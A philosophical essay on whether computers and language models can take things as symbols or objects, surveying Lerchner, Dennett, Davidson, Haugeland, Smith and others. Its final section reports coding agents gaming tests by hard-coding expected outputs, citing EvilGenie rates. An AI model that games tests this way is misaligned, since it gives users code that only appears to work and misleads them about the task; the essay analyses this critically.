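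Gualtiero Piccinini argued in *Physical Computation* (2015) that we can say what a mechanism computes without mentioning content. A computing mechanism follows a rule that depends only on certain differences between its states, and two voltages count as the same if the mechanism processes them alike. Suppose a component can output a low, middle or high voltage. If the next component switches only at the high level, the low and middle levels count as the same. The mechanism determines this grouping, although it is arbitrary which group we call "0" and which we call "1". If the output also goes to a second component that switches at the middle level, the machine uses both groupings, and we don't need to choose between them.

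Piccinini also requires a computing mechanism to have the function of computing, and he explains functions by what they contribute to the goals of organisms. So on his account, people's goals help make a laptop a computer, but they don't determine which voltages its components process in the same way.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner argues that no algorithm could make a machine conscious, because symbols exist only relative to an observer. He rejects computational functionalism, the claim that the right computation would produce consciousness on any hardware. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says the views are his own.

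He begins with the standard definition of implementation. A machine moves from one physical state, *p*, to another, *p*′, according to the laws of physics. A computation moves from an abstract state, *A*, to another, *A*′, according to its rules. The machine implements the computation if a mapping *f* always pairs the physical states with the right abstract ones:

*f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p*′) = *A*′

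In the two-level circuit, *p* could be two inputs at 5 volts and *p*′ an output at 5 volts. If high voltage counts as 1, *A* is the pair (1, 1) and *A*′ is 1. If low voltage counts as 1, *A* is (0, 0) and *A*′ is 0.

Lerchner then argues that the abstract states, and the mapping that links a machine's voltages to them, exist only in a creature that has experiences. He identifies the abstract states with concepts, which a living creature forms by picking out what many of its experiences have in common. A person, for example, gets the concept "red" from seeing red things. A program that sorts images may find what the red ones share, but Lerchner thinks that without any experience of red the result is only an address in a mathematical space.

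Lerchner next separates two processes that he thinks people confuse. In "discretization", a physical system settles into a stable state without needing an observer, as a transistor does when it holds at 5 volts. In "alphabetization", someone assigns such states to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the machine, but it makes no difference to the computation if someone has decided that both voltages count as the same symbol. Lerchner holds that physics provides the stable states, but that the alphabet has to come from a "mapmaker", a living creature that has experiences.

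He concludes that functionalists have the order backwards. In his view, physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious creatures form concepts, and only then can they assign symbols to those concepts and build computers. Computation can't produce consciousness because it requires a conscious mapmaker to begin with. A computer can simulate a conscious process by tracking its structure, but it can't instantiate the process, just as it can simulate photosynthesis without making any glucose.

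Lerchner argues against Piccinini by imagining a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the mapping, the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. He doesn't think giving a computer a body would help, because its sensors feed a converter that turns voltages into numbers according to a scheme people chose. He accepts that a robot's sensors and motors can connect its internal symbols to things in the world, but denies that this makes the symbols mean anything *to* the robot.

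### Relabelling and intervening

If the engineers swap 0 and 1 throughout their diagrams, the burglar alarm rings exactly as before. Lerchner's critics and defenders agree on this. Lerchner concludes that the symbols aren't in the machine, while Ma and Kanai conclude that whatever the machine does by itself can't depend on the labels.

Ma and Kanai distinguish relabelling a state from intervening on it. An engineer can test the claim that a component processes 2.0 and 5 volts alike by applying each voltage and watching the output. That claim could turn out to be wrong, whereas a label can't be wrong about a machine because it implies nothing about how the machine will behave. The same distinction applies to the experiments with Claude, where exchanging "spider" and "ant" inside the model changed its answer, which exchanging the two words in the researchers' notes would not have done.

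Ma and Kanai admit that scientists have to choose a system's boundary, its variables and the interventions they will consider. They claim only that once these choices are made, the system's own behaviour determines the level of detail at which its organisation shows up best. That level also depends on which measure of "best" a theory adopts. Lerchner replies that anyone who identifies a physical state as a "hidden state" of a network has already alphabetized it. This is true of identifying the state, but it doesn't follow that the organisation exists only once someone identifies it, just as a mountain blocked the wind before any geologist decided where it began.

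Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against Kanai's slogan "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They agree that voltages affect one another whether or not anyone is watching. But "the right causal organisation" is a type that many machines could share, and they think an observer has to decide which machines belong to it. This argument would also count against their own condition for consciousness, a metabolism that maintains itself, because that is a type too. If biologists can decide what counts as a metabolism without making metabolism depend on an observer, the same is true of causal organisation. Bishop and Nasuto also object that a system with the right causal organisation might have nothing at stake, but that objection doesn't depend on who assigns the symbols.

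### Whether neurons have the same problem

Neuroscientists often write 1 when a neuron fires and 0 when it doesn't. They too assign symbols to physical states, and Lerchner says that a nerve impulse becomes a symbol only when a mapmaker treats it as one. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, which defends the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), is similarly sceptical about neurons. It accepts computational models as a way to study nervous systems but rejects the claim that nervous systems literally compute.

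So the argument applies to neurons just as it does to transistors. If it works, it shows that brains don't compute in themselves either. Yet people think, and Lerchner explains this by saying that a brain's experience comes from its physical constitution rather than from computation. A chip has a physical constitution too, so to show that it lacks whatever the brain has, he needs a further premise about which physical processes produce experience. That premise doesn't follow from the point about symbols. To explain the difference, he appeals to metabolism and the organisation of living things.

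Ma and Kanai point out that nerve impulses are all-or-nothing and that synapses release their chemicals in packets, so discrete states can't count against chips without also counting against brains. They acknowledge that this doesn't refute Lerchner, who objects to alphabetization rather than discretization.

Lerchner's remarks about causes run into the same difficulty. He says a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. He would answer that in a living brain the pain is itself a physical process and so can have physical effects. A functionalist could say the same about a machine, and they would still disagree about which physical processes are experiences.

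### What follows for the machine

Lerchner compares expecting an algorithm to produce experience with expecting the formula for gravity to weigh something. The formula weighs nothing, but the planets it describes are heavy. Likewise, if computation is a description, then the description takes nothing as anything, but the machine it describes still might.

Lerchner allows that an artificial system with a suitable physical constitution might be conscious, but he denies that its program could have anything to do with it. If a chip were conscious, he argues, this would be due to its material properties, whatever algorithm it ran. But a program changes which gates open and when, so the same chip goes through different physical processes when it runs different programs. Similarly, brass gears can keep time when assembled into a clock, but not when they lie loose in a box. Whether such physical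 differences matter to experience is an open question, but Lerchner can't rule out that they do by pointing out that the silicon stays the same.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish arguments that computational functionalism is false, which may leave digital consciousness possible, from arguments that digital consciousness is strictly impossible. Lerchner claims to have shown that consciousness is impossible for algorithms of any complexity, but his argument at most supports rejecting computational functionalism.

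Bishop and Nasuto discuss a similar objection by Ron Chrisley, who points out that driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, but that doesn't mean a McLaren can't win one. Likewise, computation might not be enough for consciousness but still be a necessary part of something that is. They answer that the physical car, driver and team win the race, and that the description "McLaren" contributes nothing. That is correct, but it helps Chrisley, because the car does win. If physical processes produce consciousness, the question is which processes are needed and whether a computer could have them. Bishop and Nasuto accept that artificial consciousness is possible in principle, though they think it would require the self-maintaining organisation of a living thing. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts Lerchner's argument in full and adds that a mapmaker has to be a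 system that produces itself.

The weakest step in Lerchner's argument is the claim that the abstract states are concepts and that concepts require experience. The "1" in the table for the AND circuit is a position in a pattern, not a concept like "red", and the circuit has the pattern whether or not anyone has named the positions. People also have concepts of things they have never experienced, such as radio waves. Lerchner could reply that we build such concepts out of ones we did get from experience, which is how he explains our ability to imagine a flying red whale. That may be true of humans, but if he assumes from the start that nothing without experience can have a concept, he has already assumed most of what he is arguing for.

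Lerchner's argument is also about a different "as" from the one in the story of the robot and the chair. He asks who takes the voltages as symbols. A woman who takes a chair as a step doesn't take her nerve impulses as 1s and 0s, and may not know she has any. The robot doesn't have to read its own voltages either, but it does have to respond to whether the seat is firm and stop climbing if it isn't. Lerchner could accept this, since he grants that a robot's internal symbols can refer to things around it. He would still deny that the chair means anything to the robot, but his reason would be that the robot has no experience, not that somebody else has to read its symbols.

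## Whether taking-as needs an outside interpreter

On Lerchner's account, a voltage is a symbol only because a mapmaker takes it as one. But something in the mapmaker has to be about the voltage, and if that also needed an interpreter, there would have to be a second mapmaker to interpret the first, a third to interpret the second, and so on. Any theory on which signs mean something only because someone interprets them faces this regress. The regress stops only if there is a kind of taking that needs no interpreter, and we can then ask whether a machine could do it.

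### Where interpreting comes to an end

A walker reaches a fork and sees a wooden arrow. She goes the way the tip points, although someone could read the arrow as pointing the other way. If she relied on a remembered rule about arrows, she could have misread the rule too. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 and continues correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008. When we object, he says he was going on in the same way. We can give him another rule, but he may interpret that one in his own way too.

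Wittgenstein concluded that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they do when they follow the rule or go against it. For example, a walker who grew up among people who use signposts turns left when a signpost points left, without first interpreting it.

Saul Kripke gave the puzzle a sharper form in 1982. Suppose a woman has only added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about the woman alone determines whether she meant addition or quaddition, and that only her agreement with a community lets us say she is adding. Many readers object that Kripke treats grasping a rule as choosing between interpretations, though Wittgenstein denies this in his remark.

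Philosophers have proposed at least four places where the regress could stop.

| Stopping place | Why the walker counts as taking the arrow to point left |
|---|---|
| Practice | She turns left as people there regularly do, and they would correct her if she didn't |
| Function | Her response to arrows has the job of getting her where they point |
| Experience | The arrow looks to her as if it points left |
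| An observer's stance | We predict her best by supposing that she takes it that way |

A trained network could have functions, pick up human habits and respond to correction, though Brandom would ask whether it is responsible for what it does. If only experience can stop the regress, only a conscious machine can take anything as anything. The standard based on an observer's stance is the easiest to meet, since we can usefully predict many machines by supposing they take things in certain ways.

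### Peirce's interpretant

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, held that a sign always involves three things. In the walker's case, the *sign* is the arrow, its *object* is the way to the village, and the *interpretant* is the effect the arrow has by standing for that way. The interpretant is the effect, not the person affected, and it can be a thought, a feeling, or an action, such as soldiers lowering their muskets at an officer's command.

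In Peirce's early work, every interpretant was another sign with an interpretant of its own, so the series never ended. By 1907 he thought it could end in a habit, a readiness to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. This is close to Wittgenstein's answer, but Peirce did not restrict it to people. In a 1908 letter he defined a sign by its effect "upon a person", then admitted he had added those words only because he despaired of making his broader idea understood.

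However, not every reaction to a sign is an interpretant. Peirce remarked that when a thermometer is connected to a heating system, we call this automatic regulation and contrast it with the action of signs. An interpretant has to respond to the object by way of the sign. Suppose a delivery robot slows down at a yellow "wet floor" board. If it slows down for anything yellow, the board has only triggered the reaction. If it also checks its grip, speeds up when the floor turns out to be dry, and slows down at a puddle that has no board, its response concerns the floor. That response is a good candidate for an interpretant, and it can occur without anyone watching the robot.

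### Dennett's vending machine

Daniel Dennett approached the question through prediction. We can sometimes predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics, or from how its makers designed it to work. When we adopt the "intentional stance", we instead treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expect it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer rarely knows its program in detail, but she can expect it to protect its queen.

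Dennett imagined a vending machine built to accept US quarters. When a suitable coin drops in, the machine goes into a certain state, and we might say that it has taken the coin as a quarter. If a metal slug puts it in the same state, we call that a mistake. Dennett then supposed that the machine was moved to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966–84 from the same stock as quarters, so both coins put the machine in the same state. Accepting a quarter-balboa was an error in the United States, but in Panama Dennett counts accepting a quarter as the error.

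In Dennett's view, why the machine is there determines whether it now takes coins as quarters or as balboas. If the owner of the local soft-drink franchise chose it because it accepts balboas, it recognises a balboa correctly the first time. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing until someone puts the machine to use. Examining every part of the machine would not settle the question, because no further fact inside it determines the answer.

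Many philosophers would accept this about vending machines, but Dennett says the same about people. Suppose Jones, who knows horses, travels to a planet where a different species looks just like them. When he sees one, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or does he correctly recognise a local animal? Believers in original intentionality hold that there must be a fact about which, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no more of a fact here than about the coins.

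Dennett argues for treating people and machines alike by imagining someone who wants to sleep until the 25th century and builds a robot to carry and protect their body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and it may make plans that turn out to be bad for the sleeper. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, so does this robot. But on Richard Dawkins's picture of evolution, we too are survival machines, designed by natural selection to preserve our genes. Dennett concludes that our intentionality is also derived.

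The comparison gives a good reason to apply one standard to people and machines, but it changes what "derived" means. A road sign owes its aboutness to people who interpret it. Genes interpret nothing, and Dennett stresses that natural selection has no purposes or foresight, so human intentionality is not derived from genes in the road sign's sense. The better conclusion is that aboutness can come from a process that has none, and that it may be indeterminate where the process never had to distinguish two cases. Training might give a machine aboutness in the same way.

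### Who adopts the stance?

Adopting the intentional stance means taking something as a rational agent, which is itself a case of taking-as. So if things have beliefs only when someone adopts the stance towards them, the regress starts again. It would also be strange if what a person could believe depended on what her interpreters were able to say about her.

Dennett's early wording is open to this objection. In 1971 he wrote that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on the strategies somebody uses to explain and predict what it does. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he later took a position between the view that a science of the brain could find beliefs in the head and the view that belief is a matter of interpretation. He held that belief is objective, but that we can discern it only by adopting the predictive strategy.

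This suggests a better form of interpretationism, the view that to have thoughts is to be correctly interpretable as having them. A robot can be interpretable even if nobody interprets it, just as a glass can be breakable even if nobody breaks it. The stance would then reveal a pattern in the robot's behaviour without creating it. This answers the objection if we can say what makes an interpretation correct without appealing to another interpreter.

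Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, discusses Dennett's idea that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, which critics have attacked, "often intemperately". Bennett's own condition is that explanations by belief and desire should bring together cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. A thermostat fails this condition because one short account of its switch covers everything it does. A robot that reaches a jar by climbing a chair, stacking crates or asking its owner for help is more promising because its actions share a goal, and whether they share one doesn't depend on anyone noticing.

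### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson argued that thought needs a second person, as a partner rather than an observer. When a child learns the word "table", we need a reason to say that she is responding to the table and not to its image on her retina. Davidson's reason is that her teacher responds to the table too, and also to the child's response. If we draw a line from each of them towards the cause of their response, the lines cross at the table. Davidson called this "triangulation".

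The triangle also makes error possible. If the child says "table" and her teacher disagrees, she can learn that what seems right to her may not be right. Davidson thought that having beliefs required grasping the difference between seeming right and being right, and that grasping it required language, so he denied that dogs have beliefs. He considered the triangle necessary for thought but not sufficient, since creatures without thoughts can also respond to one another and to a common object.

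Even so, the triangle does less to settle which aspect of an object someone is responding to than which object it is. A child and her teacher may both respond to a table, the teacher to its being a table and the child to its being flat. Only further cases will separate the two, such as a flat rock that the child calls a table and the teacher doesn't. The partner supplies corrections, but a learner can also be corrected by events, as when a robot steps on a chair and the seat gives way. Davidson could reply that the robot has only changed its behaviour and doesn't grasp that it was wrong.

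A household robot and its owner can form Davidson's triangle with a chair if they can both see it and respond to each other. A model that only receives text shares no objects with its reader in this way. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests that training on text gives the model a statistical counterpart of the interpreter and a "virtual shared world". This may help explain the model's competence with words, but it doesn't meet Davidson's requirement that both parties respond to the same actual object.

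### Whether we can interpret language models as having beliefs

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish two requirements for beliefs and desires, internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy philosophers' main conditions for representation. For instance, a network trained on Othello did equally well on games with an opening that its training had left out, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

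An interpretationist asks whether beliefs and desires best explain what a system does, so such evidence about the inside of a model is not directly relevant. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether they do. They cite coding agents as evidence in favour, since these agents break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. They also note, as evidence against, that the user sets an agent's goals and that an agent often starts each session without memory. The objection they take most seriously is that a small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently.

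They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This is plausible when behaviour is consistent throughout a long conversation, but if we can posit a new agent whenever an answer changes, we can make any erratic system look consistent. The other is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. That could be true, but almost any answer might please someone, so the hypothesis explains little unless it also predicts which answers the model will give to which users.

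Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is more cautious about the words we use. He distinguishes the bare model, which only assigns probabilities to the next token, from the chatbot built around it. He finds it misleading to speak of the bare model's beliefs, because it is wholly passive. A chatbot at least does something, and he sees no harm in saying that ChatGPT "thinks" a colleague wrote a certain paper. But a person who is asked whether a pot is full can go and look before answering. For Shanahan, the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like this, and a simple chatbot can't take part in them.

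He acknowledges that his caution applies less and less as engineers add cameras, tools and robot bodies. He also insists that he is discussing when a word is appropriate, not what models really are. An interpretationist can accept most of this, because a system that goes and looks at the pot gives us far more behaviour to interpret.

### Whether a model's words need an intention behind them

A sentence can mean something when a speaker says it even if she didn't compose it, so whether a model's output has meaning is a separate question from whether the model has beliefs. Hattangadi and Schoubye, who think the outputs are meaningless, rely on examples such as "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment. They will naturally understand her as saying something true. But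 Hattangadi and Schoubye expect us to judge that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. If a model produces the sentence without any intention, nothing determines whether "bat" refers to the animal or the equipment.

They extend the argument to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to many possible languages. A speaker's intention has to settle which one she is using, for example whether "boot" means footwear or the luggage space of a car. They allow that someone can pass on a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the first speaker meant, but think this is rare.

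Sita's case is convincing, but it shows only that an intention determines what she means. If a model writes about a bat in a window, its vectors may distinguish the animal from the cricket bat. Swapping the vectors for the two senses, as researchers did with "spider" and "ant" in Claude, might then turn the story to cricket. Such a state may not be an intention to communicate, but it would favour one sense over the other. Hattangadi and Schoubye need a further argument that only a communicative intention can determine meaning.

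*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT's sentences refer and can be true because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers. The essay's author shares an email account and the name Samuel with his son. When their bank's program sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank had him in mind. Similarly, a thermostat can display the true temperature without intending anything, because its makers designed it to.

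The bank's program has a record that connects "Samuel" with an account, but the designers of a language model set up no such connection for each name. Their general wish for true answers doesn't settle whether "Tom Jones" in a particular sentence is the singer or the hero of Fielding's novel. The surrounding words and the model's internal states have to settle that. The designers' intentions would give the model's sentences derived intentionality without making the model take anything as anything, just as a thermostat's display can be true even if the thermostat takes nothing as anything.

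Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, explain a model's output without assuming that the model understands it. People speak and write in patterns, including clichés and familiar sequences of words, which they constantly rearrange like pieces of a collage. Text preserves part of this language use, and a model can learn its statistical outline. When they gave GPT-3 a survey question about strange experiences during the pandemic, it answered that it had been feeling anxious and having intrusive thoughts. Nobody had had the experiences it reported, but many people had written about similar ones.

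This explains the survey answer well, but it doesn't rule out that a model also represents some of what people wrote about, because representing a game or an animal can be a good way to predict text about it. Durt and colleagues are more convincing when they say that readers fill in the context a text leaves out, which makes a model's text seem to have more behind it than it does.

In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) name this tendency to find a mind behind fluent text and compare it with people's reactions to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in users' messages. Many users felt that it understood them. De Santis and Rizzi rely mainly on anecdotes, including their own experiences, and don't try to measure the effect. But ELIZA alone shows that people's willingness to interpret a machine is poor evidence that the interpretation is correct. Someone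 who thought ELIZA understood her troubles would have expected it to draw conclusions from them, which it couldn't do.

### What would justify attributing one aspect

If willingness to interpret is not enough, we need evidence that a machine takes something under one aspect rather than another. The substitution test can help if we apply it to what the machine does instead of to our reports about it. Suppose the household robot's owner has told it never to stand on her grandmother's chair. The kitchen chair is that chair, but the robot has not been given this information. She then asks it to fetch the jar in four separate trials.

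| What the owner tells the robot | What it should do | What this would count against |
|---|---|---|
| To use the kitchen chair | Climb on the chair | That it refuses to climb on any chair |
| To use the chair in the kitchen | Climb on the chair | That any change of wording changes its behaviour |
| To use her grandmother's chair | Refuse, or ask about the conflict | That it has lost the earlier instruction |
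| That the kitchen chair was her grandmother's | Look for something else to climb on | That it only matches phrases |

If a robot did all this reliably, with other furniture and other wordings, we could justifiably say that it first treated the chair as a step and not as the grandmother's chair. It would be like Oedipus, who would not have married Jocasta if he had known she was his mother. A description of a compass can also fail the substitution test, but nothing we could tell the compass would make it connect the North Pole with the home of the polar bears.

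The second trial is needed because Goldstein and Levinstein worry that models are unstable. If a model reacts to every change of wording, it will treat two names for one thing differently, and we will learn nothing about aspects from this. They also mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to answer that B is A. For instance, a model might name an actor's mother but not name the actor when asked for her son. The model may be thinking of the fact under only one aspect, or it may equally be failing to retrieve the fact, as when someone can translate a word from German but not into it. We could check by putting the fact in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to retrieve it from memory.

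Tests can also show which features matter to a concept. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Musker and Pavlick in which GPT-4 read stories about an object and judged whether it was a mop. The object's structure and how someone used it affected the judgement more than what its maker had intended it for, much as they do for people. GPT-4 was judging stories, so the results don't show that a robot would choose a suitable object to wipe a floor.

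Some questions about what a thing is taken as will remain undecided. Dennett imagines people who call the gas in their marshes "glug". All of it has been methane, but when visitors show them acetylene, they call that glug too. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done settles whether "glug" meant methane or any gas of that family. Dennett thinks there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake. Searle would look for the answer in what they consciously mean, but it is hard to see how people who have never distinguished methane from other gases could consciously mean methane in particular. Similarly, if nothing in a robot's training or behaviour distinguishes chairs from other firm things of the same height, we have no reason to say that it takes a chair as a chair rather than as a firm thing to stand on.

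## Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith on answering to the object itself

John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith, two philosophers who wrote about computers for decades, argued that to take something as something, a system has to distinguish the object from its representations of it and defer to the object when they conflict. A robot that can tell a chair from a crate may still fail to do this. Suppose its map of the kitchen puts the chair by the window, but someone has moved the chair into the hall. If the robot drives to the window and tries to climb onto the chair, it has acted on the map as if the map were the chair. A better robot sees bare floor through its camera and corrects the map. But the camera image is another representation, so preferring it to the map is not quite the same as deferring to the chair itself.

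### Two bishops on white squares

Haugeland gave his account in "Truth and Rule-Following", an essay in *Having Thought* (1998), starting with chess. A piece of wood is a bishop because of how it may move under the rules, so a bottle cap could be one too. There are bishops only where players hold the pieces to those rules.

Haugeland thinks this takes two kinds of skill, as Jackman explains in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*. "Mundane" skills let a player recognise a bishop, see which square it is on and move it. "Constitutive" skills let her tell whether what she recognises fits the rules. Suppose she leaves the room early in a game and comes back to find both her opponent's bishops on white squares. She can see this as easily as any legal position, but it can't happen, because each side starts with one bishop on each colour and bishops move diagonally.

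Haugeland uses the term "excluded zone" for cases that players of a game could recognise if they occurred, but that the rules make impossible. He thinks any domain of objects needs such a zone. Without one, the rules would never give a player a reason to doubt what she saw.

If the player ignored the two bishops and played on, she would no longer be playing chess. She may have mistaken a pawn for a bishop, her opponent may have cheated, or somebody may have bumped the table. Haugeland says that players who insist on the standards have "a resolve not to stand for it" when the pieces don't meet them. They find out what went wrong and fix it, or they give up the game.

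This also offers a way to deal with the disjunction problem, the difficulty of saying that someone who takes a fox for a dog has made a mistake. In Jackman's example, a person takes a distant cow for a deer, then walks closer and sees a cow. The two sightings conflict only if she holds that deer don't turn into cows, and the conflict gives her a reason to withdraw the first. Further views of the cow "gang up on" the sighting that doesn't fit. But she has to be committed to the standard that deer don't turn into cows, because if she gave it up at the first sign of trouble, no sighting could count against another.

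Haugeland also wanted to allow that a whole community can be wrong. If everyone in a town treats a nod as a greeting, then it is one, but they can all be mistaken about which animals are deer. A community's practice therefore can't be the final standard for what counts as a deer. According to an editor's note in a 2013 collection of Haugeland's writings on Heidegger, he came to hold that at least some people must be able to take responsibility for keeping shared practices accountable to the things themselves.

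Jackman objects that this protects the standards from error. Haugeland says that changing the constitutive skills changes the game. If all cats turned out to be robots, Haugeland would have to conclude that there had never been any cats, whereas most of us would say we had been wrong about cats. Jackman is right about cats, because people can't decide what a cat is the way they can decide what a bishop is in chess. But a taker still can't ignore a conflict between findings and standards, though it may have to give up either one.

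### Why computers "don't give a damn"

A player who didn't care whether the game was proper would have no reason to insist on anything. Haugeland had made caring central to understanding in 1979, in an essay on programs that process language. *Haugeland’s understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) quotes his complaint that "computers don't give a damn". One of his examples was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". A reader has to work out that the raincoat was wet, which was hard for the programs of the time. But Haugeland thought this kind of common sense would not be enough. Many texts deal with guilt, folly or self-respect, and he held that only a being "that cares about who it is" can care about these things, and so only such a being can read.

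In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland explained how responsibility is connected with intentionality. For anything to be about something, there has to be a difference between being right and being wrong, and that difference has to depend on the things themselves. Scientists make this possible by accepting laws that rule out most conceivable results. When a result conflicts with a law, a scientist who didn't give a damn would ignore the conflict. Haugeland calls a scientist's concern to resolve it ordinary responsibility. If every attempt fails, she needs a deeper kind of responsibility, the willingness to give up the whole theory and perhaps her profession as she has known it.

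A taker therefore need not be made of cells. Haugeland adapted this requirement from Heidegger's account of care, and Lemelin stresses that the "death" involved is the collapse of a way of making sense of things, such as a scientific discipline, not the death of an organism. In 1979 Haugeland wrote only that machines lack a personality "at present", but by 2006 he was confident that computational machines could not take responsibility at all.

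Haugeland argued in the interview that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to execute whichever program has the highest priority. He considered the reply that a person who refuses out of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule, and called it "absurd, and even vile", which expresses a conviction but isn't an argument. His comments on Searle's Chinese room in the same interview suggest a better reply to him. There he sided with the critics who look to the whole system and not to the man inside it. Likewise, a computer's processor can't refuse an instruction, but a system running on it might. A language model can decline a request while its chips carry out every operation as programmed. The fact that the chips do so doesn't settle whether the model declines responsibly.

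### Smith on registration, reckoning and judgement

A person or machine has to pick out an object before it can answer to it. Smith thought early artificial intelligence skipped this step, because its programs started with a list of objects and reasoned about them. He used "registration" to mean finding the world intelligible as containing objects, properties and relations. Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his view that a world of separate objects is "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence runs".

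Smith uses the example of a group of islands, which Keer (2022) discusses in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*. The number of islands depends on whether a rock that just breaks the surface counts as one, and that question probably has no definite answer. A sailor and a bird-watcher might count differently, each with good reason. Smith thought neural networks had made real progress on this problem because they start from something like the millions of pixels in an image and have to find the objects in it.

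Smith also warned researchers against the "inscription error", in which they build their own categories into a system and then report having discovered them there. Toribio (1999), in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, a review of Smith's *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), gives the example of AM, a mathematics program. Its programmer later conceded that AM owed much of its success to the mathematics implicit in the programming language. Smith tried to avoid the error by explaining how subjects and objects become distinct without assuming either at the outset, but Toribio argues that he failed. The warning also applies to an AI system that uses a computer. People have already separated and named the files and folders it deals with, so its success with them is weak evidence that it could register objects for itself.

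In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith contrasts two kinds of intelligence, reckoning and judgment. In announcing a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, he described reckoning as the calculative rationality that computers excel at. A reckoning system handles representations that people can interpret as being about the world, but it can't hold them accountable to the world. In *Computational Reflections*, Smith adds that even calling a set of bits an instruction requires an interpretation.

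Smith calls the other kind "judgement". A taker with judgement can take objects to be objects. It knows that things may not be as they appear, and it defers to the world when its representations are wrong. Smith added that the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it", and that a taker has to take itself to be a knower. Mitchell reports that Smith saw no approach to artificial intelligence that would lead to judgement. But he didn't restrict judgement to living things, and he expected people to share the world with "synthetic intelligent creatures" before long.

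### The swapped USB stick

Suppose someone clicks a button to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer starts, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the file is copied to that one instead. The computer doesn't detect the swap. In a passage that Keer quotes, Smith says it can't even distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that fits it at that moment.

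If the computer checked the stick's serial number, it would detect the swap unless the trickster had copied the number too. But it would still be tracking a description, "the stick with this number". A person wouldn't notice a good enough swap either, and Smith accepts that there may be no detectable difference at the moment of copying. On his view, representations and the social practices around them let us deal properly with things we are no longer in contact with, such as the stick in the trickster's pocket.

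A fairer test, then, is how a system responds when it learns of the swap. Suppose the owner finds out and tells it.

| Question | A system that tracks whatever is in the drive | A system that tracks the owner's stick |
|---|---|---|
| Did the copying succeed? | Yes, the file is on the stick in the drive | No, the file is on someone else's stick |
| What remains to be done? | Nothing | Find the original stick and copy the file to it |
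| Is there any further problem? | No | A stranger has the file |

The copy command in Smith's example can't give the answers in the last column. A current language model very probably could, at least in words, and if it also controlled the computer, it could act on them by refusing to mark the job as done. That would meet the part of Smith's demand about telling an object from a description of it, but it wouldn't show that losing the file mattered to the model. I separate these two parts because the first is clearer than the second. Keer finds Smith fairly specific about keeping track of things beyond immediate contact, but much vaguer about the rest of judgement, which Smith extends to prudence and even virtue.

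### Agents that pass the tests

Coding agents, language models that edit files and run programs with little supervision, seem to do much of what Haugeland and Smith ask. An agent may claim to have fixed a bug, run the tests, and withdraw the claim when one fails. It may also reread a file after changing it, and so rely on the file's actual contents instead of the edit it attempted. In both cases, the correction comes from something other than the agent's own text.

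But a test is only a partial description of what a program should do. Suppose a user wants a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests cover three lists. An agent could hard-code the answers by writing a function that recognises those three lists and returns stored results. The function fits the description "passes the tests", as the trickster's stick fits "what is in the drive", but it isn't what the user wanted.

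*EvilGenie* (2025) measured how often this happens. It gave three commercial coding agents 154 programming problems in a setting that allowed them to cheat. On the 145 clear problems, one agent never hard-coded the test cases, and the other two did so about 1% and 2% of the time. The remaining nine problems were ambiguous because the tests rejected some solutions that the wording allowed. Each agent hard-coded the test cases on two to four of them. Nine problems are far too few to give a reliable rate, but the difference is large.

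An agent that writes a sound solution to an ambiguous problem and sees it fail the test is in a similar position to the player with the two bishops. Given how the agent understands the problem, the failure shouldn't be possible. It may have misread the problem, or the test may be too strict. Haugeland's player would try to find out which, and would say so if she couldn't. An agent that hard-codes the expected output removes the conflict without finding out what caused it.

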